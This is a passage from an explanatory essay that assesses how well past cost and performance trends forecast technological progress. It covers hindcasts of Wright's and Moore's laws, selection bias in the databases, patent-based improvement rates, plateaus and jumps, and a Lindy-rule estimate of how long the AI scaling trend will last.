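2. Fit each law to the data from before that year.
3. Use the fitted law to forecast the cost in each later year for which the database has a figure.
4. Record the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and the actual cost, so that a forecast of double the true cost counts as the same size of error as a forecast of half.
5. Repeat for every other possible year, technology and law.

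A law with enough adjustable parameters can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, a problem that can be detected by hindcasting. One of the six laws tested, by the economist William Nordhaus, combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large and erratic errors, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

Among the other five, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A version of Wright's law with a one-year lag did about as well. Goddard's law, in which costs depend on annual production, did worse at short horizons. A combination of Goddard's and Wright's laws did worse at long horizons, probably because it had an extra parameter to estimate. Moore's law also did slightly worse at long horizons, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

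Forecast error varied roughly ten times as much between technologies as between laws, and the differences between technologies were about as large as the average error. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Forecast errors grew at an increasing rate as the horizon lengthened. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly with the horizon, typically by 2.5% a year. As an illustration, they used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the typical size of the error, so the true cost could easily fall outside them.

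Lafond and colleagues later compared Moore's and Wright's laws again, using a different statistical model. Wright's law forecasts costs from cumulative production, which a real forecaster would have to guess for future years. Lafond and colleagues used the actual figures, but even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better. Both laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

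Cumulative production is a running total, so one unusually good or bad year hardly changes its growth rate. If yearly production grows at an average rate g with spread s, the growth rate of cumulative production has a spread of about s · √(tanh(g/2)), a formula derived by Lafond and colleagues. When production grows by 10% a year, give or take 10 points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. Cumulative production therefore grows almost exponentially, which is the condition under which Sahal's argument makes the two laws the same.

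So the near-tie doesn't show whether producing more of something makes it cheaper. Testing that would require data on many technologies whose production sped up, stalled or collapsed, and Nagy and colleagues say their database doesn't have enough of them. The answer matters a great deal for policy, because if it does, a government could bring costs down sooner by subsidising production. It matters less for judging whether past cost trends could have been extrapolated, since Moore's law is nearly as accurate as Wright's law and needs no forecast of production.

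### Errors from 53 technologies on one distribution

Planners need to know how likely a large forecasting error is, as well as the average error. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tried to predict the whole distribution of errors. They began with 66 technologies, mostly from the same database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record, so their selection depended on the outcome.

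They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift. The logarithm of the cost changes each year by the drift plus a random shock:

ln p(t) = ln p(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks have a standard deviation K, the technology's volatility. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a trend line, which implies that costs will return to the line after an expensive year. In a random walk, the shock is permanent. Solar power costs, for example, had risen in the years before 2009, so the trend-line forecast began with a sudden drop back to the line. A random-walk forecast would have started from the latest price.

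The forecasts are easy to calculate. If a product cost $100 five years ago and costs $60 now, the estimated drift is ln(60/100)/5, or about −0.102 a year, and the forecast for three years from now is 60 · e^(−0.306), or about $44. If the product turns out to cost $50, the logarithmic error is ln(50/44.2), or about 0.12. A positive error means that progress was slower than forecast. The prices in the years between affect only the estimate of K, not the drift.

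Farmer and Lafond fitted each forecast to only the five most recent yearly changes, which takes six years of data. They chose this short window to get as many forecasts as possible from short records. They could make 8,212 forecasts by starting from every feasible year and forecasting every later year on record. Of these, 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

Those totals overstate the amount of independent evidence. A series of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, so long series dominate. The 79-year series for American milk supplies 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, about a third, and about a fifth of the forecasts looking 20 years ahead or less. Only nine of the 53 technologies have records long enough for a forecast 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving each technology equal weight didn't change the overall picture. The forecasts also overlap. A forecast for 2000 made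 in 1990 uses mostly the same data as one made in 1991, and mostly the same unexpected changes affect both. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of data sets with the same structure, ran the same forecasting procedure on them, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

If the random walk is the right model, the error of a forecast h years ahead has two sources. One is the shocks that arrive during those h years. Each has spread K, and since independent shocks partly cancel out, together they have a spread of K√h. The other is the error in the estimated drift. An average of m yearly changes has a spread of K/√m, and the forecaster multiplies that error by h. Adding the variances gives the spread of the logarithmic error:

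K · √(h + h²/m)

Farmer and Lafond used this formula to compare forecast errors across very different technologies. They divided each error by the spread that the formula gives for that technology and horizon, so a ten-year error for transistors can be compared directly with a two-year error for beer. The scaled errors should all follow a single distribution, Student's t, which resembles the normal distribution but has fatter tails because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few data points.

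The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that part of each year's shock carries over into the next year. They added a parameter, θ, for the share that carries over. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the errors at every horizon from one to 20 years within the range expected from simulations, though only barely at one year. The pooled errors also fitted the predicted distribution, and Farmer and Lafond found little sign that extreme shocks were more common than the model assumed.

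Some of that success comes from choosing θ to match the errors. Farmer and Lafond point out that a single value had to fit 20 horizons at once, and that there might have been no value that did. This is a fair defence, but their estimates of θ from the individual cost series averaged only about 0.25, which their tests reject as too low to explain the errors. They think that short series give poor estimates of θ, and that using one value for all technologies is probably wrong. The higher θ that matches the errors may also be compensating for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift.

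The strongest evidence that trends persist comes from a further test, in which Farmer and Lafond varied the length of the fitting window. If drifts changed often, outdated data would make forecasts from long windows worse than those from short ones. Instead, errors shrank as the window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as expected if each technology's drift never changed.

The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, they slightly overestimated how fast costs would fall, though fewer technologies have records that long. The model doesn't include a limit on progress, so some flattening of the trends would produce this pattern, but other things would too.

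### Forecasting the transistor ten years ahead

The transistor has one of the best records in the data, with 38 years of costs and so 37 yearly changes. Its drift is −0.50 and its volatility K is 0.24. Over ten years, that drift multiplies the cost by e^(−5), so the middle forecast is that a transistor's cost will fall to 1/148 of its starting value.

For a forecaster with five yearly changes to work from, the spread of the logarithmic error is 0.24 · √(10 + 100/5), or about 1.31. Using Student's t with four degrees of freedom, a 95% range extends 2.78 spreads either way. This is 3.65 in logarithms, or a factor of about 38. The transistor might cost a quarter of its original price or less than a five-thousandth of it.

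With all 37 changes, the spread is 0.24 · √(10 + 100/37), or about 0.86, and the range extends 2.03 spreads either side of the central forecast. The factor falls to about 5.7, so the forecast cost is between roughly 1/26 and 1/840 of the original. The range narrows mostly because the drift is known better. Uncertainty about the drift accounts for about a fifth of the variance with 37 changes, down from two-thirds with five. The rest of the variance comes from future shocks, which more past data would not help predict.

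These ranges are too narrow because they don't account for autocorrelation. With θ = 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond use for all technologies, the factor of 5.7 becomes about 10. The transistor's own series suggests a θ of only 0.19, which would make the factor about 7. The corrected formula is a poor approximation for five changes, but the range would certainly be wider than a factor of 38.

The transistor was also unusually steady for something that improved so fast. Technologies that improved faster generally had more volatile costs, and a straight-line fit gives volatility K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (rate of improvement). At the transistor's rate of 0.50, the fit gives a volatility of 0.40, compared with the transistor's actual 0.24. With a volatility of 0.40, the 37-change range would be a factor of about 18 even without autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected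 this relationship, but suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. People who use the transistor as their reference case for a fast trend are likely to expect too little variation as well as too much speed.

### When a trend breaks

A sceptic could object that a formula with a constant drift assumes what it is supposed to prove. Farmer and Lafond raise a version of this objection when they ask how anyone knows that solar panels won't get more expensive over the next 20 years while coal gets cheaper. They agree that trends sometimes change abruptly and say their data include several clear examples. They didn't model these breaks, but they didn't remove them either, so whenever a trend broke after the date of a hindcast, the measured errors included the resulting miss. They conclude that breaks are neither large enough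 nor common enough to make forecasting useless.

The ranges should therefore cover possible breaks in a trend, as long as future breaks are about as frequent and severe as those in the data. This makes them more useful than ranges that apply only if the trend continues. But they describe technologies in general, and the formula doesn't use what a forecaster may know about a particular product, such as that it is close to a physical limit or that its buyers have lost interest.

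Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen by roughly 10% a year for about three decades, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending the trend to 2030 gives about $0.15, with a 95% range of about $0.02 to $1.13 after accounting for autocorrelation. Despite the long record of falling prices, they put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%, or about 1% without the correction for autocorrelation.

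The same approach can compare two technologies. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor that costs a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and isn't improving on average. With its price falling 10% a year, solar closes that gap in about 11 years, so from 2024 it is more likely than not to be cheaper. How confidently one can say which is cheaper in the years before and after depends on how volatile both prices are.

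To check whether their results depended on a few technologies, Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time removing a random half of the 53. Forecast errors grew with the horizon in the same way each time. This suggests the pattern didn't depend on a few of the technologies in their data, but the test can't show whether it would hold for technologies that nobody had recorded.

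### From costs to the spread of technologies

François Lafond has since reviewed this research in *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025), a chapter for a Santa Fe Institute volume on the economy as a complex system. The chapter gives a brief history of technological forecasting, brings together a decade of work on forecasting models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET Oxford), and sets out a research agenda. Its main result, according to INET Oxford's *Forecasting technological progress*, is that rates of progress are persistent enough for forecasting in "many technologies", though not necessarily in all.

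Lafond cites some later research on questions that the hindcasts left open. In a 2022 study, he, Greenwald and Farmer used the Second World War as a natural experiment to examine whether stimulating demand can drive costs down. War orders raised production for reasons that had little to do with cost, which is rare in peacetime data. Another paper, still in progress when he compiled the list, is about how predictably technologies spread.

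That last question matters because all the tests above concern cost or, in a few cases, a similar measure of performance. Many famous reference cases concern something else, such as the failed projections of solar installations and the air speed record. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. They also extrapolated the growth of solar energy, as a rough illustration without error estimates, and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. With 2027 less than three months away, solar is still far short of that.

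## Which technologies are missing from the databases?

A technology could enter these hindcasts only if someone had measured its cost in the same unit for years and published the figures. Researchers then had to find the series and decide to keep it. Several of these steps favour technologies that were improving.

### How a technology got into the cost data

Nagy and colleagues kept only the published series whose unit meant the same thing throughout and that had at least ten years of figures for both cost (or price) and production, with no year missing.

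The first rule favours simple goods. A tonne of ammonia was the same thing in 1950 and 1970, but it is hard to define a unit of software or surgery. The second rule excludes any product that disappeared within ten years. Farmer and Lafond accepted slightly shorter series, such as eight years for the sweetener sorbitol, but they needed seven years of data to make and score even one forecast, so a product that failed after three years was still excluded.

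Researchers could apply these rules only to technologies with published figures. Much of the database comes from studies of experience curves, which plot cost against cumulative production, the relationship Wright's law describes. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that such studies don't provide a representative sample of technologies, which limits how far their results apply elsewhere. They add that they know of no database with suitable costs for all products. People have little reason to draw an experience curve for a product whose cost never fell, so the selection probably began long before these researchers saw the data.

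Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's analysis. Many of those series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy that promoted the experience curve as a guide to business strategy, and they stop at about that date. Manufacturers make most of these chemicals from oil or natural gas, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, so the data end just before the event most likely to have broken the trends. Some of the series also overlap. Farmer and Lafond removed near-duplicates, but low-density polyethylene still seems to be on their list twice under different names.

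Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their data. Average production growth was positive in all 51 series that Lafond and colleagues used. This was true even of black-and-white television sets, whose production in the last recorded year was about six times that in the first, so the series evidently ends before colour sets took over. The database therefore shows how costs behave in growing industries and contains very little about declining ones.

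Missing data can also exclude fast-improving technologies. Lafond and colleagues started from Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies and dropped two. One was DNA sequencing, which had no production figures. Its cost had fallen by about 57% a year, faster than that of any other technology on the list. The other was the electric cooking range. They estimated how many units had been made before the records began by dividing the first year's output by its growth rate, which was zero for the range.

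### The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, leaving 53. For each technology, they took the yearly changes in the logarithm of its cost and calculated how likely an average fall at least as large as the one observed would be if there were no underlying trend. They dropped those for which this probability was above 10%. Aluminium was kept at 9%, while free-standing gas ranges were just above the cutoff.

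The other twelve were nuclear electricity, crude oil, motor gasoline, onshore gas pipelines, power from combined-cycle gas turbines, Brazilian ethanol, American corn, refined cane sugar, magnesium and three industrial chemicals. Six of the 13 are energy technologies. Of the original ten energy technologies, only solar panels, concentrating solar power, wind turbines and geothermal electricity remained. Someone who looked only at the remaining data would conclude that energy technologies always get cheaper.

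Only nuclear electricity and crude oil rose in cost on average over the full record. The costs of the others mostly fell slightly or erratically. Corn, for example, fell by about 2% a year, roughly the same as milk, which easily passed the test. But corn's yearly changes varied about eight times as much as milk's, and its record was less than half as long, so the test could not distinguish its trend from zero. The test therefore favoured steady trends as well as falling ones.

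A more serious problem is that the test used each full series, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Suppose a product's cost falls by 5% a year for ten years and then rises by 5% a year for ten years, with both rates compounded continuously. A forecaster at the halfway point would expect the cost to fall by another 39% over the next decade. Instead it rises by 65%, to 2.7 times the forecast. But because the average change over the full 20 years is zero, the product fails the test and the results leave out this large error.

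The test is less likely to remove trends that only flatten. If the cost in this example stopped falling after ten years and stayed level, it would still have fallen by an average of 2.5% a year over the full record. The product would usually pass if the random yearly changes had a spread of 5 percentage points, but would fail more often than not if the spread were 10. A long improvement followed by a short plateau would nearly always pass. So the filtered data still include some trends that stopped, but probably too few that stopped early or reversed.

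Missing technologies affect claims about how often trends continue. Farmer and Lafond kept only the technologies that had clearly improved over their full records, which left 53 of the original 66, or 80%. That share depends on what counts as a technology. In a footnote, they mention that in other work they looked at oil, coal, gas and more than a hundred minerals, and that none of the prices changed by as much as a factor of ten over a century. If a hundred of those minerals were added to the list as technologies that had not improved, the share would fall to 32%. Extracting a mineral surely involves technology, so no list is obviously correct.

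The effect of the exclusions on forecast accuracy is less clear. Refined cane sugar was one of the easiest technologies to forecast in the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues, who did not require the technologies they included to show a significant improvement. A steady price with no trend is easy to extrapolate, so dropping such products removes some good forecasts along with any bad ones. The result most at risk is Farmer and Lafond's evidence that each technology's drift stays constant, because technologies whose costs fell and then rose are the most likely to be missing.

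Farmer and Lafond could have checked how excluding the 13 technologies affected their results. They vary the fitting window, remove random halves of the 53 they kept and, in their appendices, extend the forecasts beyond 20 years and simulate more extreme shocks, but none of these checks restores the 13. By their formula for how many forecasts a series allows, the 13 would have added 1,717 forecasts to the 8,212 they made, or about a fifth more.

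They say they were interested in technologies that are improving. That is reasonable, but a forecaster knows only that a technology has improved so far. A fairer test would use only the data available at each forecast date and keep every technology that met the selection criteria then, whatever happened to it later.

Farmer and Lafond say that their basic results are not sensitive to which data they include, but their evidence is a check on random halves of the dataset, which can't show how the excluded technologies would have behaved. They call their results a lower bound on the forecast accuracy that better data would allow. Less noisy cost figures would probably improve the forecasts, but adding the failed technologies that are missing could make them less accurate.

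Nagy and colleagues argue that including many independent data sets helps make any biases random rather than systematic. This is a good argument about measurement error, which they were discussing, because a mistake in the price of beer has little to do with a mistake in the price of transistors. It doesn't work for selection, because a longer list drawn from the same literature has the same bias.

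### Records of performance

Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has worked with colleagues on a separate collection that measures performance more directly. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) analysed 28 technology domains. A domain is a set of products that serve the same function using the same body of knowledge, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs belong to different domains. The measures include energy stored per kilogram for batteries and bits per cubic centimetre for hard disks. These capture improvements that the price of one battery or disk would miss.

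Performance fitted an exponential trend well in all 28 domains. Magee and colleagues also tested whether performance followed the number of patents, their measure of effort, but fewer than half the domains fitted that relationship comparably well. Performance grew exponentially even in domains where patenting did not. They concluded that Moore's law describes long-term change across many designs better than experience curves do, though experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory.

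Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the data with two more domains, hybrid corn and magnetic materials, in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. Improvement rates range from 1.2% a year for corn yields to 65% for optical telecommunications. The rates are compounded continuously, so 65% means performance nearly doubles every year.

The collection has only 398 data points, about 13 per domain on average, and fuel cells and 3D printing have five each. The researchers looked for long series from credible sources, so the collection also excludes technologies that nobody measured for long. They checked how well an exponential fitted past data, which is an easier test than forecasting years not used in the fit.

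They also fitted the trends only to record-breaking points. This makes sense for tracking the best available technology, since the release of a worse product doesn't mean the better one can no longer be made. But it leaves out plateaus. If performance grew by 10% a year until 1980 and then stayed level until 2000, the record-breaking points would all date from 1980 or earlier, and the fitted rate would still be 10%. The finding that every domain improves exponentially is therefore partly a result of how the researchers selected the points. They published the other points too, so someone could repeat the analysis with all of them.

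Aircraft are one of the most frequently cited examples of a trend that stopped, but an exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the collection's aircraft series. The series runs from 1926 to 1975, so it ends too early to show how much difference it made when speeds levelled off in the 1970s. It also measures passengers carried multiplied by speed, so a larger aircraft counts as progress even if it is no faster.

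### Rates estimated from patents

Direct measurements of performance will probably never exist for most technologies, but many of them have patents. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) tested whether a domain's patents could indicate how fast it improves. The ten measures it tested on the original 28 domains included the number of patents, how new they were and how often they cited scientific papers. One measure, which combined the importance of patents with how quickly later ones cited them, had a correlation of 0.76 with the improvement rate and so accounted for about 58% of the variation.

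*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, by Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee, extended this approach to US patents in general, using those granted between 1976 and mid-2015. The method has four steps:

1. Pair every class in the American patent classification with every class in the international one, and treat the patents that belong to both as a possible domain.
2. Discard pairs that share fewer patents than chance would produce, assign each patent to the largest pair it belongs to, and keep pairs with at least 100 patents.
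3. Measure the centrality of each patent, which is how often it lies on a chain of citations connecting other patents.
4. Convert the average centrality of a domain into an improvement rate, using the equation fitted to the 30 measured domains.

For example, the American and international patent classes for combustion engines share 20,575 patents, so they form a domain. The classes for image projectors and electrical switchboards share only two patents, fewer than the roughly nine expected by chance, so that pair is excluded.

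The equation has the form

K = c · e^(bX)

where K is the yearly improvement rate, X is the average centrality, and c and b are the fitted constants. Because the relationship is exponential, a small difference in centrality among the most central domains makes a large difference to the estimated rate.

The resulting 1,757 domains contain 97% of the patents. Their estimated rates of improvement ran from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for network management software, which would mean performance growing almost tenfold every year. The average was 19%, but more than 60% of domains were below 12.5%. If the estimates are right, Moore's law is unusual but far from unique, since 201 domains, about one in nine, were faster than the 36.5% that the researchers took as the rate for integrated circuits.

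Patent data remove one source of selection. Patent offices grant patents before anyone knows whether a product will sell, so patent records include many technologies that never lasted long enough to produce ten years of prices. But patent data also leave out some technologies. Benson and Magee point out that inventors can't patent some discoveries and that companies keep some inventions secret. Singh, Triulzi and Magee excluded more than 11,000 groups with fewer than 100 patents each, and they say these may include some important emerging technologies.

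The larger difficulty is how far off the predicted rates may be. Triulzi and Magee list predictions from a close variant of the method beside the measured rates for the same 30 domains, of which these are eight:

| Domain | Years measured | Measured rate | Rate predicted from patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | 1988–2002 | 65.1% | 37.5% |
| Integrated circuits | 1972–2006 | 36.3% | 43.6% |
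| Electronic computation | 1943–2007 | 33.0% | 102.0% |
| Genome sequencing | 1970–2004 | 29.3% | 12.4% |
| Aircraft | 1926–1975 | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| Solar panels | 1968–2009 | 9.5% | 16.1% |
| Magnetic materials | 1917–2008 | 4.8% | 17.9% |
| Hybrid corn | 1996–2015 | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The predicted rate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 domains, which is accurate enough to help tell fast technologies from slow ones but far too rough to forecast any one of them. The researchers fitted the equation to these same domains, so its errors elsewhere are probably larger. It also overestimated the rate for all six domains with measured rates below 6%, which suggests that some of the slowest technologies in the larger set improve even more slowly than predicted.

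The estimates are least reliable for the domains with the highest estimated rates. The top 20 are all related to software, but none of the 30 measured domains is. Singh, Triulzi and Magee say that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in software. The fastest measured domain improved at 65% a year, so an estimate above 200% is far outside the measured range. The measured domain closest to software is electronic computation, for which the prediction was three times too high.

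Singh, Triulzi and Magee found that the distribution of rates resembled the one for Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, that the centrality scores did not look like the product of random grouping, and that assigning each patent to only one domain barely changed the average rate. None of these checks compares a prediction with a newly measured rate. The resemblance to Farmer and Lafond's distribution is also weaker support than it seems, because those 53 technologies had already passed a test for improvement.

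MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives rates from 2% to 216%, slightly different from the figures in the version published later, and has a different software domain at the top. It also reports that the researchers had founded a company to develop the method and applied for a patent on it, so they have a commercial interest in its accuracy.

A more basic limitation is that the equation can't show how often trends stop. It is an exponential, so the rate of improvement it gives is always above zero. It would show nuclear electricity improving every year, whatever had happened to its cost. It also gives each domain a single constant rate, so a technology that improved until 1990 and then stopped would look the same as one that improved more slowly throughout. Using patents brings failed technologies back into the sample, but the equation then shows all of them improving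 steadily.

### Records of use

Other datasets record how widely people used a technology. The best known is the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset (CHAT), which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn released in 2009. It covers more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800, with measures such as the number of telephones or tractors in a country and the amount of steel it made by each process. The energy researcher Gregory Nemet and colleagues compiled HATCH, a newer dataset of adoption over time, and used it to consider how quickly methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air might spread.

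These records cover technologies in decline, which the cost series mostly lack. CHAT has figures for sailing ships, telegrams and old methods of steelmaking, all of which lost ground to newer technologies. It is therefore a better source for studying what happens to a technology after its peak.

But adoption can level off for reasons unrelated to technical progress. The number of telephones in a country stops growing quickly once nearly everyone has one, even if telephones keep improving. Adoption datasets, too, omit inventions that never found users, because a technology has to spread far enough for somebody to count it. An adoption dataset could help someone judge the IEA's projections of solar installations, which are about how much people will build, but it would be much less informative about the air speed record.

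## How often do trends stop, and can a stop be foreseen?

Cost and patent data show how fast technologies improved, but they are poor at showing when improvement stopped. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, studied this more directly in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). It marked where eleven long performance records, such as the fuel efficiency of farm tractors and the longest bridge span, rose and where they went flat. It found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21.

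### Eighteen plateaus

The land speed record stopped rising three times, for 12 years from 1909, for 24 years from 1939 and for 27 years from 1970. In 1960 an observer could reasonably have concluded that cars had reached their limit. Then jet-propelled vehicles arrived, and the yearly gain in the record rose from 1.8 miles per hour to 164, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

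By contrast, lasers raised the record for the brightest artificial light by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, but the record then stayed the same from 1976 to 1995. A forecaster who had extended the trend from 1976 would have overestimated the 1995 record by a factor of several hundred billion. Tractor fuel efficiency stopped improving in 1940 and hadn't started improving again when the data ended in 1970.

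AI Impacts suggests several possible causes:

- Engineers reach a physical limit, such as the Carnot efficiency, the most work that any engine can get out of heat.
- They perfect a basic design, and progress waits for a new one. The idea comes from Devendra Sahal, whose data make up three of the eleven series.
- The system that uses the technology can't get any bigger.
- Prices change. Cheaper fuel, for example, gives tractor makers less reason to save it.
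- Research money and staff go elsewhere, as they did in the Second World War, when several of the plateaus occurred.
- Governments regulate.

An engineer can calculate the Carnot efficiency in advance, but nobody could have seen the war coming by looking at a chart of locomotives.

AI Impacts picked out the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis. Its 18 plateaus include two periods when growth in the energy of particle accelerators slowed but never stopped completely. At least three others were still going on when the data ended, so the average length of 21 years is an underestimate.

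The 23 periods of progress add up to about 460 years and contain 18 stops, or one every 26 years (about 4% a year). The rate for trends in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts was collecting examples of progress stopping, and a trend that never paused was unlikely to be included. The examples aren't enough to support the group's summary that trends "frequently" plateau.

### Jumps, and the plateaus after them

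Eight of the eleven series came from the older project, which looked for sudden jumps in other technologies because AI Impacts wanted to know how likely AI is to jump ahead of its trend. AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it gained 100 years' worth of progress in five, so the jump was 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

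AI Impacts examined 38 trends (37 by one count) and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps (Grace 2020). These include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. On average these jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress.

The 32% is weak evidence about technology in general because of how AI Impacts found its trends. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions from a Facebook question, a Quora question, personal contacts and a bounty on its website, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then favoured trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that were easy to find. It used no formal selection procedure because it wanted to see how easy large jumps are to find, and it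 describes its collection as "heavily skewed" towards them. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound, and Grace's list of open questions includes what a more random sample would look like.

This is unusually candid, and it makes the figures more useful than those from lists that don't include where their cases came from. There is still reason to think jumps aren't very rare. Grace raised her estimate because the group kept finding them in places where it wasn't particularly looking. But the ten events aren't independent, since four involved getting people, messages or weapons across the Atlantic faster.

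The group's choice of trends probably also inflated the number of plateaus. A record that leaps ahead is harder to beat, so a flat stretch tends to follow, and part of that stretch exists only because progress arrived early. A television mast built in 1963 put the height of the tallest structure 20 years ahead of its trend, and AI Impacts dates a 46-year plateau in that record from the same year. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by Grace's account nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

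Superconductors show that a predicted stop can be wrong. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and the highest such temperature rose slowly after their discovery in 1911. Physicists took a Nobel-winning theory of 1957 to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1987 a ceramic passed 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was around 125. The record then stayed flat for 27 years, at a level where the theory hadn't suggested a stop.

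Grace thinks people could have foreseen some of the jumps. Planes became faster than ships long before they could fly across the Atlantic, so the speed record for the crossing was bound to jump once their range reached about 1,600 miles. The same happened with intercontinental missiles. In both cases, people could have foreseen the jump from the trend in the technology that was catching up, but not from the record itself.

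### Forecasting the next advance in electronic components

In October 2026, M'Hamdi and Jeong published a more systematic test of foresight, *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*. It used about 1.74 million records of electronic components from the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. "Punctuated equilibrium" is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability interrupted by short bursts of change.

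They tracked capabilities such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the level that only the best 1% of that year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the best such level so far. They defined an advance as the frontier rising more than about 26% since the previous year with enough data.

In 29 capabilities that they picked by hand, they found 63 runs of consecutive years with an advance, and 49 of these (78%) lasted a single year. Over the three years starting with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the improvement on average. Some of this follows from the definitions. A frontier defined as the best so far can only rise or stay level, and a capability that improves by a steady 20% a year never registers an advance. The share of single-year runs doesn't depend much on the threshold for an advance, staying between 72% and 83% for thresholds from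 12% to a doubling. But they haven't compared the pattern with what steady progress and noisy data would produce, which they acknowledge is necessary.

The forecasting test covered 204 capabilities. For each year from 2005 to 2023, a model fitted to the earlier years estimated the chance that each capability would advance that year. Capabilities advanced in 262 of 2,393 cases, or about 11%. The basic model used four facts about the frontier's past: two measures of its recent change, the time since its last advance, and its level.

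M'Hamdi and Jeong measured how likely each model was to rank a capability that advanced above one that didn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The basic model scored 0.539 in 2009 and 0.621 in 2016. Adding twenty market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers and changes in products below the frontier, made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years, by 0.042 on average. In the 40 cases where the larger model predicted a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, only 10% of the capabilities advanced.

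Another of their scores is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an advance and 0 for none, so lower is better. The basic model scored 0.0980. Giving every capability the same 11% chance every year would have scored 0.0975. Choosing 11% would have required hindsight, but the comparison still shows how little the frontier's history helped.

The test has several weaknesses. There were only four advances in 2009, the data don't include prices or sales, and electronic components may differ from other technologies. M'Hamdi and Jeong also included only capabilities that had changed by at least about 41%, so those that never improved are missing, much as they are from the cost data.

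Their result is compatible with the fairly successful hindcasts of cost. A forecaster may know roughly how far a trend will go in ten years, with a margin of error that accounts for past breaks, without knowing in which year it will pause.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also checked whether a capability that had gone a long time without an advance was less likely to have one soon. It was slightly less likely, but the pattern disappeared when they allowed for slow changes in how often advances happened. So even knowing how long a plateau had lasted helped little in predicting when it would end.

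### The Lindy rule

A forecaster who can't foresee a stop can still estimate how likely one is. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses the Lindy rule to do this for AI, doubling the trend's present age to get its likely lifespan. He gives the example of a visitor to a geyser. An eruption within the hour is quite likely if the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, but very unlikely if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, because the visitor would have had to arrive at the end of an enormous cycle.

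The calculation is short. Suppose a trend lasts T years in total, and someone looks at it at a random moment, when it is a years old. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend will last more than t years only if that fraction is below a/t, so

P(T > t) = a/t

Alexander counts AI's current trend from 2019, the usual start date for the "scaling era", so it was seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it lasts more than nine years in total is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years of his writing is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. It has an even chance of lasting more than 14 years in total. If the trend started in 2017, which he also mentions, the chance that it ends within two years is 18%.

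He writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven is the median. The mean is infinite because, by this formula, one such trend in ten lasts more than 70 years, one in a hundred more than 700, and so on.

The formula is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The general version is (a/t)^α, and the forecast depends heavily on α. With α = 2, the mean remaining life is seven years, but the median is only 2.9 years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 40%. A reader who takes "on average" literally therefore gets a much more sceptical forecast than Alexander's from the same rule.

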